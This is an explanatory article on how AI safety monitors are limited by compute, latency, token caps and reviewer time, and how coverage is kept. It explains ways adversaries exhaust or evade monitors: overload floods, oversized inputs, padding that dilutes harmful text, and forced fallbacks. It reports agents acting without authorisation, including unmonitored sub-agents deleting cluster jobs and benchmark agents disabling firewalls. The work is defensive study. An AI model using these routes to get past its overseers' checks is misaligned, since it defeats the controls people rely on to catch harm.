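# Limited monitoring budgets in AI safety checks: how they are exhausted and how coverage is kept

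## Why can't an AI service check everything with its best monitor?

An AI service such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT uses a large language model to respond to users' text. A small number of users ask for things the provider does not want to supply, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Models that work as agents, running programs and changing files on a user's behalf, also occasionally take actions nobody authorised. Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests and take only authorised actions, but the training is imperfect, so they add monitors, which are automated checks on the system's inputs, outputs or actions. Many monitors are classifiers, which are models that score a piece of text or an action as harmful or harmless. Others are general-purpose language models prompted to judge what they read.

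The best monitor a provider could build would probably be a model as capable as the one it watches, with access to the whole conversation, time to reason, and an expert available for doubtful cases. Running all of that on every message would cost too much and take too long, so providers use weaker monitors on most of their traffic. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes such a compromise in the safeguards that keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Much of the report's evidence about these safeguards came from people who had tried to break an earlier set of classifiers. The classifiers in production were smaller and had a stricter target for false alarms, and Anthropic warned that they might therefore be less robust than those trials suggested.

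A service's monitoring budget is the limited computation, time, money and human attention it has for checking. Following a single request shows where that budget goes.

### One request, from prompt to review

Suppose a user pastes in a forty-page contract and asks for a summary. Language models process text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, so the contract is about 27,000 tokens long and the summary perhaps 500.

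An input check reads the prompt before the main model starts on it or at the same time. The service can then let the prompt through, refuse it, or add instructions to the main model's prompt to steer the reply. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding such instructions when a classifier suspects an attempt to produce spam or malware.

An output check runs while the model writes its reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design, tested at Anthropic, in which a single classifier first assesses the prompt alone, then scores the reply in batches of tokens as the model produces them, using the preceding conversation as context. The service can therefore cut off a reply that starts harmlessly and turns harmful. If the user had asked an agent to email the contract to the other party, a monitor could check that action too,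 ideally before the email was sent.

The service then writes the exchange to a log, which every later check depends on. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report, describes a case in which an employee ran an agent outside both logging and monitoring. The agent started sub-agents, and one of them deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

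Offline monitoring then checks records after the event, without holding up traffic. Anthropic points out that offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones because they don't face the same limits on delay and computation. They can also look across many exchanges. For example, one technique Anthropic uses is to summarise individual interactions and then analyse the summaries to find accounts whose activity looks harmful only in aggregate. This requires keeping logs for long enough to compare them. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a move towards keeping data for 30 days on the most capable models, partly because the company had caught several attacks made through stolen accounts or keys only by looking across many requests over time.

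In the last stage, people read what the automated stages flag and decide whether to warn a user, close an account or correct a classifier that made a mistake. They almost certainly never see the contract.

Services differ in which of these stages they have, and not every request goes through all of them. For example, Anthropic exempts some users from the real-time classifiers when their legitimate work requires it, after vetting them by hand.

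### Four budgets that can run out

The most obvious limit is computation per request. A monitor as large as the main model, reading the same 27,000 tokens, would roughly double the computation needed to handle the contract. Providers therefore use smaller models, but *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) estimates that even a smaller separate classifier can add about 25% to the computing bill. A service may also run several classifiers at once, each for a different kind of harm, and Anthropic says they must process trillions of tokens. To limit computation, a service can set a per-request limit on how much text, or how many separate checks, a monitor will handle.

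A provider can also save by checking fewer exchanges. The sampling rate is the fraction of traffic it checks, and this can vary widely within one company. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an offline monitor that checked every extended-reasoning output from the common agent tools in the company's internal traffic. Another checked a quarter of the consequential actions of common coding agents, but only 0.02% of miscellaneous traffic. Anthropic was already widening its coverage in August 2026, when its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced offline monitoring for most other internal use of its frontier agents.

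Complete coverage is possible for providers willing to pay for it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company began monitoring all of GPT-6 Astra's tool-using work in external deployment for misaligned behaviour when it released the model, "with significant compute cost". Such a commitment leaves open how good a monitor the provider can afford to run at that scale.

Reviewers' time is much harder to expand than computing power, because it takes years to train someone to judge a suspicious exchange about virology. Review queues stay short only if earlier steps limit how many cases reach them. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's internal pipeline passed about 50 cases a week to its researchers for manual review after automated filtering.

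Monitoring is also limited by how much delay users will accept. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues observe that a separate classifier that checks outputs adds at least one pass of computation before the text can go out. Hardly anyone would notice this in a chat, but an agent may take 200 actions to finish a task, and a half-second check before each one adds 100 seconds. Checking actions afterwards removes the wait, but the monitor can then no longer prevent them, and the agent can do a good deal more before the review. IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of completion, and that a faster version could eventually allow checks before actions.

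A provider that is short of one budget can often use another instead. It can check more traffic by using a smaller model, or use a larger model by checking after the event, when nobody is waiting for the result. Each of these trades has a drawback, and describing it exactly requires four terms.

### Why most alerts are false

Coverage is the share of traffic, or of one request, that a monitor examines. Recall is the share of the harmful items it examines that it flags. Under random sampling, multiplying the two gives the share of all harmful items flagged, so a check with 95% recall that runs on a tenth of the traffic flags about 9.5% of the harmful exchanges. A high recall figure can therefore overstate how much harmful traffic a check catches. Anthropic reported that a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons caught almost 95% of the harmful examples in a synthetic test. The company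 then ran it on "a percentage of Claude traffic", so the share of all harmful conversations about nuclear weapons that it catches must be lower.

Coverage can even fall to zero while recall stays the same, and then the monitor's quality makes no difference. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for all traffic from the vendors that supply it with human feedback, about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned them off also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. A later search of the surviving transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse.

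Most traffic is harmless. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a check flags, and the base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

If a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, it has 100 harmful exchanges a day. A check with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, run on every exchange, would flag 90 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would receive about 10,090 alerts a day, of which fewer than 1% would be real.

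In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

share of alerts that are real = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Because *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless *f* is tiny as well. Perfect recall would lift the share of real alerts in the example only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate does far more:

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
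|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

Published classifiers fall in the upper half of this table. The first generation of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later built a version that refused 0.05%. If harmful requests are as rare as in the example, 1 in 100,000, nearly all of those refusals must be false positives. That rate is only an assumption, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also treat harmful inputs as a negligible fraction of production traffic. On the imaginary service, the newer version would refuse about 33,000 fewer harmless exchanges a day, but fewer than one in fifty of its alerts would be real.

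The argument is older than language models and comes from research on intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins on computer networks. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works it out for a small installation with a single security officer. The computers there produce a million log records a day, and two intrusions each leave traces in about ten of those records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. With a detector that never misses, about two thirds of the alarms are genuine if the false-alarm rate is 1 in 100,000, but only around 2% are if it is 1 in 1,000.

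Axelsson expected the officer to stop taking alarms seriously well before that point, even if there were few enough to investigate every one. His evidence came from studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had yet run the experiment in computer security. He also doubted that the problem would ease with time, because faster computers produce more records but not necessarily more intrusions. Likewise, if an AI service's harmless traffic doubles while the 100 harmful exchanges stay at 100, the false alerts double too and the share of real ones roughly halves. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022) returned to the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and called for researchers to analyse false positives as closely as true ones.

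This arithmetic matters most for alerts that a person has to read, because reviewers can't read 10,000 a day. When a classifier blocks automatically, a false positive annoys a user but takes no reviewer's time, so a provider may tolerate a different rate there. The arithmetic also changes when a service judges whole accounts instead of single queries. Anthropic expects that a non-expert seeking help with a weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, which gives such a service more than one chance to notice that person.

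### What an adversary might try instead

The problems described so far arise without anyone trying to make them worse. An adversary who cannot fool a check may instead try to stop it from running, limit it to part of the material, or make sure its alert goes unread. Axelsson expected a similar problem in intrusion detection, with more attacks targeting the detection systems themselves as more organisations installed them. The adversary could be a user or an outsider whose text an agent picks up from a web page or an email, and providers also have to allow for the agent itself being misaligned.

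Disguised content is a different problem from an exhausted budget. An adversary who disguises harmful content expects the monitor to examine it and score it wrongly. That is a failure of recall, and the remedy is a better classifier. The design that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested, which reads each reply together with its prompt, was a response to disguised content. When a budget runs out, even an excellent classifier may never be run on the harmful material, or its alert may sit in a queue. A better classifier doesn't solve either problem, and if it is also larger, it uses up the computation sooner and can make the shortage worse.

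Some attackers send large volumes of requests only to run up a provider's bill or take the service down, and the provider soon notices. An attack on the monitoring budget leaves the service running normally. The damage comes from whatever gets through unchecked, which the provider may not discover for a long time, if ever.

Both kinds of attack depend on what the service is designed to do when it cannot complete a check. If it fails open, it lets the traffic through, so a flood of requests larger than the checks can handle leaves some traffic unexamined. If it fails closed, it blocks or holds the traffic, and the same flood causes an outage for ordinary users. A popular new feature that doubles traffic overnight forces the same choice without an attacker, and for the first few hours the provider's staff may not know whether they are dealing with an attack or ordinary demand.

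## What happens when a request exceeds what a check can handle?

A single request can also be too big for a check, even when traffic is low. Suppose a user submits a 40,000-token document to a service whose input check accepts at most 10,000 tokens at a time. The service can reject the document, check only the first 10,000 tokens, skip the check, or split the document and check every piece.

| Response | Calls to the check | Coverage of the document | Tokens that reach the model unchecked |
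|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the document | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Check the first 10,000 tokens | 1 | 25% | 30,000 |
| Skip the check | 0 | 0% | 40,000 |
| Split it and check every piece | 4 | 100% | 0 |

If a document is too long to check, the system can reject it or let it through unchecked. Rejection leaves no gap in the monitoring and requires only measuring the document's length, but the user gets nothing. That may be fine for a website's comment box, but it is a poor solution for a language model because working with long documents is one of its main uses.

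Checking only the first quarter of the document takes little compute, but "nothing found" is easy to misread as applying to the whole document. If a harmful passage is equally likely to be anywhere and the check has 90% recall, the chance of flagging it is 0.25 × 0.9, or about 23%. The chance could be much lower against an adversary who knows about the limit. The service could keep unchecked text from the model by giving it only the checked part, but the user would then get a summary of only a quarter of the document.

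Splitting covers everything, at a cost that grows with length. A document of *L* tokens needs *L*/*C* calls, rounded up, if the check accepts *C* tokens at a time. Each piece reaches the check without its surroundings, so a passage that falls across a cut may be harder to recognise. Overlapping neighbouring pieces by *v* tokens reduces that problem and raises the number of calls:

calls = 1 + (*L* − *C*) / (*C* − *v*), with the fraction rounded up

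With an overlap of 1,000 tokens, the example document would need five calls instead of four. Each extra piece also adds a chance of a false alarm.

### What commercial services do with long text

Google Cloud sells a service called Model Armor, which screens prompts and responses for other companies' AI applications. Its filters look for jailbreaks (prompts written to talk a model out of its rules) and prompt injections (instructions planted in a web page or document for a model to pick up), as well as several kinds of harmful content. Each filter has its own token limit, and Google has raised most of them a long way:

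| Filter | Limit in June 2025 | Limit in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and prompt injections | 2,000 | 65,536 |
| Hate speech, harassment, dangerous or sexually explicit content | 10,000 | 65,536 |
| Child sexual abuse material | 10,000 | 65,536 |
| Sensitive data | 130,000 | 130,000 |

The forty-page contract from the last section is 27,000 tokens long. In 2025 it would have exceeded every limit except the one for sensitive data, but it now fits within all four.

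Google also changed what happens when a text exceeds the limit, which probably matters more. In its 2025 documentation, Google Cloud stated that for longer text "the accuracy of the detection is reduced, but no error is returned". A developer who sent in the whole contract would have received no error indicating that the check was incomplete. Now, if a filter finds nothing in an oversized text, it returns "execution skipped" and a message about the token limit, instead of the "no match found" that a complete check would return. If it finds something, it reports a match as usual.

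The new status helps only if the customer's application acts on it. A program that blocks matches and lets everything else through will treat skipped text as clean. The same applies to Model Armor's other limits. For example, it doesn't scan files larger than 4 MB.

Microsoft sets a much lower limit in Azure AI Content Safety, its equivalent service. Prompt Shields, the part that looks for jailbreaks and prompt injections, accepts a prompt of up to 10,000 characters, plus up to five documents totaling up to another 10,000. At about four characters to a token, the prompt limit is around 2,500 tokens, or just under four pages of the contract. Anything longer produces an error, according to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, a page from the feature's preview.

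A developer is less likely to overlook an error than a status field, but still decides how to handle it, and their program might catch the error and send the prompt to the model anyway. A check may also fail differently from how its documentation describes. Another Azure feature tests whether a model's answer is supported by its sources. In March 2025, a user reported in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy* (J C, 2025) that it gave wrong results above 750 characters, although the documented limit was 7,500 and the error message appeared only above that. This is one user's report, but a developer can easily run the same test by sending inputs just below and just above a check's stated limit.

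Microsoft advises customers of its text moderation feature to split longer texts. Several gateways, programs that sit between an application and the AI services it uses, do this automatically. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* describes a gateway that cuts text at word boundaries into pieces of up to 10,000 characters and blocks the whole request if Azure flags any piece. The gateway in TrueFoundry's *Azure Prompt Shield* limits pieces to 9,500 characters because it and Azure count characters slightly differently. It cuts at paragraph breaks where it can, and its pieces never overlap.

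Gateways also schedule the calls differently, which greatly affects the delay on long inputs. TrueFoundry sends up to ten pieces at once by default. The gateway in API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* sends them one after another. The contract is about 108,000 characters long, so TrueFoundry would split it into 12 pieces and API7 into 11. If each call took 200 milliseconds, TrueFoundry would need two rounds, or 0.4 seconds, and API7 would need 2.2 seconds.

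The gap widens as the input gets longer. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic (2026) added to its coding agent in November, can read a million tokens at once. On the same assumption, TrueFoundry would take about 9 seconds to check an input that long, and API7 would take about 80. API7 sets no maximum number of pieces and no overall deadline. Its time limit, three seconds in the example configuration, applies to each call, so checking the contract could take up to 33 seconds without any call timing out.

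TrueFoundry's cap of ten is also meant to stop one oversized request from using up an Azure rate limit that other requests share. Microsoft allows 1,000 Prompt Shields requests every ten seconds on its standard tier. That is plenty for short messages, but the million-token input alone would need more than 400. Splitting therefore gets around the per-request limit partly by using more of the rate limit for the whole service.

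It also costs money. According to LiteLLM, Azure bills per block of 1,000 characters and counts a partial block as a full one. LiteLLM's example price is $0.38 per 1,000 blocks. At that price, checking the contract would cost about four cents, roughly a hundred times as much as checking a one-line question. LiteLLM stops sending pieces once Azure flags one, so mainly harmless documents incur the full charge.

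Amazon Web Services (AWS) faced a similar problem in its web application firewall, which compares incoming web requests with rules that describe known kinds of attack. The firewall can protect ordinary websites and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, a product that connects AI agents to tools. According to AWS, the firewall inspects only the first 8 KB of a request's body for some products. For others, including AgentCore Gateway, the default limit is 16 KB. Customers can raise it to 64 KB, though AWS's *Body* mentions additional processing fees. If the firewall allows a request, it forwards the whole request, including the part it couldn't inspect.

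Customers choose between three settings for oversized requests:

- Continue: apply the rule to the part within the limit.
- Match: treat the request as if it had matched the rule. If the rule's action is to block, the firewall blocks every oversized request.
- No match: treat the request as if it hadn't matched, and go on to the next rule.

None of these options splits the request. An administrator using the AWS web console has to pick one, but a configuration written in code defaults to Continue, which checks the first part of the request and forwards the rest. AWS recommends a stricter setup, with explicit exceptions for requests that have to be large and a block on all other oversized ones. It also warns that ready-made rule groups may not handle oversized requests the way a customer needs, and suggests adding a size rule that runs before them.

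That guidance suits web forms, where legitimate requests are nearly always short, but it works poorly for an AI service. The contract is about 105 KB as plain text, so the firewall would inspect only about 60% of it even at its maximum limit. A provider that followed the guidance would either refuse most long documents or make so many exceptions that the rule would have little effect.

### When the check returns no answer

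A request of ordinary size can also go unchecked if the monitor is overloaded, unreachable or too slow. The documented defaults for these cases vary considerably between products.

Google's agent platform, on which companies run its Gemini models, can call Model Armor automatically to screen prompts and responses. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips this check and carries on if Model Armor is not available in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Google Cloud says it built the integration for high availability and acknowledges that this "can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses".

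Other faults on the same platform do produce an error. A request fails if the customer's screening template, which holds its choice of filters, doesn't exist in the region that handles the request. In blocking mode, the platform also reports permission and quota problems. Google Cloud sets Model Armor's default quota at 1,200 queries a minute for each project, shared by all the project's applications. A busy application could therefore use up the quota and leave none for a quieter one, but the customer should be notified.

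API7 does the opposite by default. Its gateway blocks the request if Azure fails or times out, and for text moderation it also blocks any model output that it couldn't scan. Customers can reverse both settings. TrueFoundry lets customers enforce the check, enforce it but ignore errors, or only audit, and the default is to enforce. When TrueFoundry splits a long prompt and detects an attack in one piece, it blocks the request even if another piece returns an error and the customer has chosen to ignore errors.

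Agent developers face the same choice when they write their own checks. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents lets them attach a function that can approve or stop an action. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic added an option that blocks the action if the function crashes "instead of letting it run". Developers have to turn this option on; otherwise, the action still runs when the check crashes.

### Monitors that run out of tokens before they answer

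Failures like these usually leave an error message, but a reasoning model used as a monitor can fail without one. It writes hidden reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning counts towards any cap on the length of its reply. Developers set caps to control cost, but if the cap is too low, the model uses it all on reasoning and returns an empty reply.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, asked two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the risk of 100 prompts with a single number between 0 and 1. Half the prompts were harmless, and half were harmful requests with a machine-generated string attached, of a kind designed to mislead classifiers. With a cap of 16 tokens, no model returned a valid score for any prompt. With a cap of 500, both OpenAI models scored all 100 prompts and Gemini scored 99,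 and all three separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones perfectly.

The program that reads the replies needs a rule for empty ones. Leong's program gave them a default score of 1.0, the highest risk. In an earlier trial, 12 of 31 models had appeared to rate every input as dangerous. Leong at first suspected their training, but the default score caused most of the effect. The program erred on the safe side by producing false alarms. A default of 0 would have passed every harmful prompt, and the records would have shown a monitor that was running and finding nothing.

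Between those two caps, the share of valid replies from o3 followed an S-shaped curve:

share of valid scores = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*T* − *T*₅₀)))

*T* is the cap in tokens, *T*₅₀ is the cap at which half the replies are valid, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. *T*₅₀ was 46 tokens and *k* was 0.173 for harmless prompts, compared with 117 tokens and 0.047 for harmful ones. At a cap of 100 tokens, the fitted curve puts the share of harmless prompts that get a valid score above 99.9%, but only 45% of harmful prompts got one in the test. A developer who tested that cap on ordinary traffic would see almost no invalid scores.

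Leong estimates that o3 needs about 59 tokens to score 90% of the harmless prompts and about 164 for the harmful ones. These figures come from one model and one scoring instruction, with 20 prompts of each kind in the main harmful test. The harmful prompts also differed from the harmless ones in length and in the attached string, so the experiment can't show which difference raised the requirement. All three models in the comparison are now old, and Leong has no data on how often real services use such tight caps. Whatever the exact numbers, developers should test a cap on harmful examples as well as harmless ones.

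Raising the token cap doesn't always help. When Leong gave ten models at least 200 tokens each, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still returned no valid score for any of ten harmful prompts. Leong therefore advises developers to treat an empty reply as a failed check, never as evidence that the content is safe. Developers then have to decide what the service should do when a check fails.

### Should the service fail open or fail closed?

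The imaginary service from the last section handles 10 million exchanges a day, or about 116 a second, and 100 of the day's exchanges are harmful. Suppose its check can handle 150 a second, and a flood of requests raises traffic to 300 a second for an hour. The check can then examine only half of the exchanges in that hour.

If the service fails open, 540,000 exchanges go unchecked in that hour. Harmful ones normally arrive at about four an hour, so on average about two of the unchecked exchanges are harmful. If the service fails closed, it turns away all 540,000 to stop those two. On these figures, most providers would probably fail open.

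The calculation assumes that harmful requests keep arriving at their usual rate. That is reasonable if the extra traffic comes from a popular new feature. But if an adversary caused the extra traffic to get something past the check, the unchecked half may contain far more than two harmful exchanges, and they may be worse than usual.

If a check fails closed, blocking requests it can't process, an attacker can deny service to other users by overloading the check instead of the main model. The check may have much less capacity than the model. Separate quotas can contain the damage. At Google Cloud, for example, heavy use in one project doesn't reduce another project's quota.

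The right choice depends mostly on the harm the check is meant to prevent. A provider screening for help with nerve agents might well accept an hour's outage to stop two harmful exchanges, but a provider screening for rude language would not. API7 similarly advises its customers to fail closed when strict enforcement matters more than availability. A service can apply different policies to different checks, and it probably should, since one request may pass through several.

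### Can a service do something in between?

When a service can't complete a check, it can let the request through, refuse it, hold it, try again after a delay, restrict what the model may do, or use a check that needs fewer resources.

Holding a request works well when nobody is waiting for the result. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a setting that pauses an unattended session of Claude Code, its coding agent, at a particular action. Another program or a person can then look at the action, and the session resumes from the same point, so no action runs unchecked and no work is lost.

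Holding requests works badly in a long flood, though. In the example above, the service would receive 150 more requests a second than it could check, and after an hour 540,000 would be waiting. Once traffic returned to normal, the check would have spare capacity for only about 34 a second, so clearing the backlog would take more than four hours. Most people in a chat would have given up long before then, but their requests would still be in the queue.

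Retrying after a short delay helps with brief faults. When Azure reports that it is overloaded or temporarily unavailable, TrueFoundry retries up to twice. It waits about 200 milliseconds at first and never much more than a second, unless Azure specifies a longer wait, and it gives up immediately if that wait is more than five seconds. It varies the waits slightly at random so that many requests don't return at the same moment. However, retries add to the load, and in the worst case each request makes three calls to a service that is already overloaded. Retries can cover a fault that lasts a second or two, but during an hour-long flood the gateway must still either let requests through or refuse them.

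For agents, restricting what the model may do is probably the best of these compromises. If the monitor is down, an agent can still read files and draft text while the service blocks it from sending email or deleting anything. Anthropic has moved Claude Code in this direction. Its auto mode uses a classifier to judge actions that would otherwise need the user's permission. In November 2026, Anthropic changed this mode for some users, including those who connect through a gateway. If its server can't check an action, Claude Code now either asks the user or denies the action. With a separate setting, Claude Code denies every action it would otherwise ask about and continues with the rest of the task. A service that failed closed completely would stop the whole session instead of blocking one action.

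Asking the user for permission is less safe than it sounds, because it takes human attention, and people who see many such requests tend to approve them. It is also weaker than a firm rule. SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* reported in 2026 that when a command was too long to check in full, Claude Code asked the user for permission instead of applying rules that should have blocked the command. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix for "parse-fail fallback deny-rule degradation" in version 2.1.90, released on 1 April. The entry describes the fix as part of hardening permission checks for PowerShell, a Windows command tool; the link to the reported flaw comes from Cyber Security News. Eight days later Anthropic fixed a related fault that had let some compound commands bypass mandatory permission requests.

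A long agent session can exceed what a check can handle even when each action is short. Another fix in the same changelog, from 14 April, concerns sessions whose transcripts had become too long for auto mode's safety classifier to read at once. In those sessions, one of Claude Code's tools asked the user for permission. That was a cautious way to fail, but Anthropic classed it as a bug, presumably because people choose auto mode to avoid such questions.

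The remaining option is to fall back on a cheaper check, and the loss of quality can be modest. Leong compared general-purpose models as monitors on 49 harmful prompts. GPT-5.1 flagged 46 of them, at $0.30 per 1,000 calls. GPT-4o mini flagged 41 at about a ninth of the cost, and both had a false-positive rate below 1% on 1,000 harmless prompts. A service that switched from GPT-5.1 to GPT-4o mini during a flood of requests could check about nine times as many for the same money and, on this small sample, would miss about one more harmful prompt in ten. That is far better than leaving half the traffic unchecked. Checks that read text as it streams in may also avoid part of the problem. Model Armor's streaming checks, for example, have no token limit.

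A cheaper fallback gives an adversary a reason to force the switch, because the service is then easier to fool. The 49 prompts were designed to mislead a different classifier, so they don't show how GPT-4o mini would do against an adversary who had prepared for it. Anthropic's November change suggests some caution about fallbacks. Previously, when the server couldn't check an action, Claude Code could use a classifier built into the program. Anthropic turned this fallback off by default for the affected users, who can restore it with a setting.

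## Does a monitor that reads a long input still notice a small harmful part?

A monitor can read every token of a request and still miss the harmful part. Suppose someone slips a 200-word harmful passage into the forty-page contract, and the monitor reads all forty pages and finds nothing wrong. Coverage is already 100%, so raising the per-request limit won't help. Recall has fallen because so much harmless text surrounds the passage. Such padding can be deliberate, but a long document or a day of ordinary agent work has the same effect.

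Raising a limit can expose this problem. Model Armor's filters now accept the whole contract, but a customer still needs to know how well they detect a short harmful passage in a text that long.

### How much recall falls with length

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested how input length affects 15 guardrails, which are openly available classifiers that screen text going into or out of a language model. They surrounded short harmful and harmless samples from 17 safety benchmarks with neutral Wikipedia text, making inputs of 256 to 32,768 words (about 44,000 tokens). Average recall fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest. The average false-positive rate barely changed, so a provider that judged its classifier by complaints from wrongly blocked users would not notice the drop in recall.

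GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, an OpenAI model, lost only 15 points of recall, while four other guardrails ended up catching fewer than one harmful sample in ten. For two guardrails, more than a third of the replies to the longest inputs were unreadable to the test program, much like the empty replies in Leong's experiment.

To test whether length alone makes inputs harder to monitor, Chen and colleagues filled the space with copies of the harmful sample instead of Wikipedia text. Recall fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a 51-point drop when they used Wikipedia text. Most of the loss therefore comes from diluting the harmful sample with unrelated text.

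Monitors probably miss harmful passages in long inputs because of attention, the calculation that sets how much each earlier token influences a language model's next one. The attention weights add up to 100%, so more harmless text leaves less for the harmful passage. Chen and colleagues found that in six guardrails, the harmful passage's share of attention fell by a factor of three to five between the shortest and longest inputs. The score for "unsafe" also fell relative to the score for "safe". When the researchers hid everything except the harmful passage from the guardrails in inputs of 8,000 words or more, recall rose from 48% to 70%.

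The six guardrails still lost between 33 and 41 points of recall when the padding was chat logs, program code or Chinese text instead of Wikipedia. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) had already found that language models got worse at picking out harmful sentences as the number of harmless ones grew. Chroma's *Context Rot*, a July 2025 report on 18 language models, found that performance became less reliable as inputs got longer, even on simple tasks.

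### Monitoring an agent's whole transcript

Coding agents produce much longer inputs than these. A transcript records the user's instructions, the files the agent opens, the commands it runs and their output. If each action adds 2,500 tokens, an agent that takes 200 actions leaves a transcript of 500,000 tokens, more than eighteen times the length of the contract.

In May 2026, Martin and Roger reported in *Classifier Context Rot* that the transcripts monitors have to judge often exceed that length, while earlier benchmarks for agent monitors rarely went past 100,000 tokens. They built two sets of longer tests. For the first, they took a harmless transcript from Claude Code and added an obviously malicious command, such as one that sends the user's data to an outside address. For the second, which has subtler attacks, they joined harmless Claude Code transcripts to transcripts from a benchmark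 called MonitorBench, in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall.

The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, far more capable models than the guardrails in *LongGuard*. Each received an instruction similar to the one Anthropic uses for offline monitoring, and the researchers adjusted the wording until each model flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts. On the firewall test, the models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than with the original transcript alone. Each model also missed at least one obvious attack in the long transcripts.

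A ratio like this can mislead because it depends on the starting miss rate. An increase from 1% to 30% is thirtyfold and one from 30% to 60% is only twofold, but in both cases the monitor misses about 30 more attacks in every hundred. Martin and Roger also didn't measure false-positive rates precisely, so their comparisons of one model at different lengths are more reliable than their comparisons between models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may do better.

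### What helped, and what didn't

Giving the monitor a larger reasoning allowance usually raised recall, but GPT-5.4 gained nothing from it on the firewall test, and Opus 4.6 left much of it unused.

Martin and Roger also tried adding a note to the transcript after each of the agent's tool calls, reminding the monitor to look for malicious actions. This helped with the obvious attacks but not with the firewall attacks in heavily padded transcripts. Each reminder adds only a sentence or so, so a provider loses little by trying them.

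Checking at several points during the session helped too. Each check reads the transcript from the beginning up to the latest action, so the monitor gets several chances to notice a dangerous one, and more frequent checks worked better. The drawback is the amount of rereading. For *n* evenly spaced checks on a transcript that ends up *L* tokens long:

tokens read = *L* × (*n* + 1) / 2

On the 500,000-token transcript, a monitor that ran ten checks would read 2.75 million tokens. If it ran a check after each of the 200 actions, it would read about 50 million, a hundred times as much as with one check at the end.

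A server can avoid most of this by storing the computation for the part the monitor has already read. Ferrao and Kumar (2026), in *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents*, built two small monitors that work this way. This made checking after every action 3.7 times faster for the larger monitor and 1.9 times faster for the smaller. Their transcripts averaged only about 12,000 tokens, and the saving grows with length. However, their main test suite for detection leaves out every transcript over 28,000 tokens, so it doesn't test the monitors on the long sessions where frequent checks would be most useful.

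Martin and Roger got disappointing results from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. They trained GPT-4.1 on monitoring tasks of up to 65,000 tokens. Training on real transcripts with one-line attacks inserted made the model much better at catching the obvious attacks, which were very similar to the training examples, but produced no statistically significant gain on the firewall test. They also tried generated records, such as a log of company spending with a policy on which employees needed approval for what. Training on these produced a small gain on the obvious attacks and made the model worse on the firewall test. More varied logs didn't help.

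Martin and Roger suspect that the first dataset mainly taught the model to notice commands that looked out of place. The trials show that a provider shouldn't trust a large gain on a test that resembles the training data. They don't rule out that training could work, because the training examples were less than a tenth as long as the hardest tests and GPT-4.1 was already an old model.

### When harmless records look worse than harmful ones

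On long records, monitors can miss attacks, but they can also become more suspicious of harmless records than of harmful ones, as Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Paranoid Monitors*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

Their tests use a task from a benchmark called SHADE-Arena. An agent reads a user's emails to work out how much she owes her friends, then pays them. The researchers lengthened the records with irrelevant searches of emails and files, up to more than 50,000 tokens. They made each record in two nearly identical versions, one harmless and one with a violation, such as paying the wrong person or spending money from a forbidden budget. A monitor rated each version from 1 to 5 for suspicion. The measure of success is the suspicion gap:

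suspicion gap = average score of harmful records − average score of harmless records

In records of more than 30,000 tokens, some monitors gave the harmless versions higher scores on average than the harmful ones, and beyond 50,000 tokens Claude Sonnet 4.5's average scores for the two were nearly equal. When the averages are equal, changing the threshold for flagging a record helps little, because it increases or reduces the flags on harmful and harmless records together.

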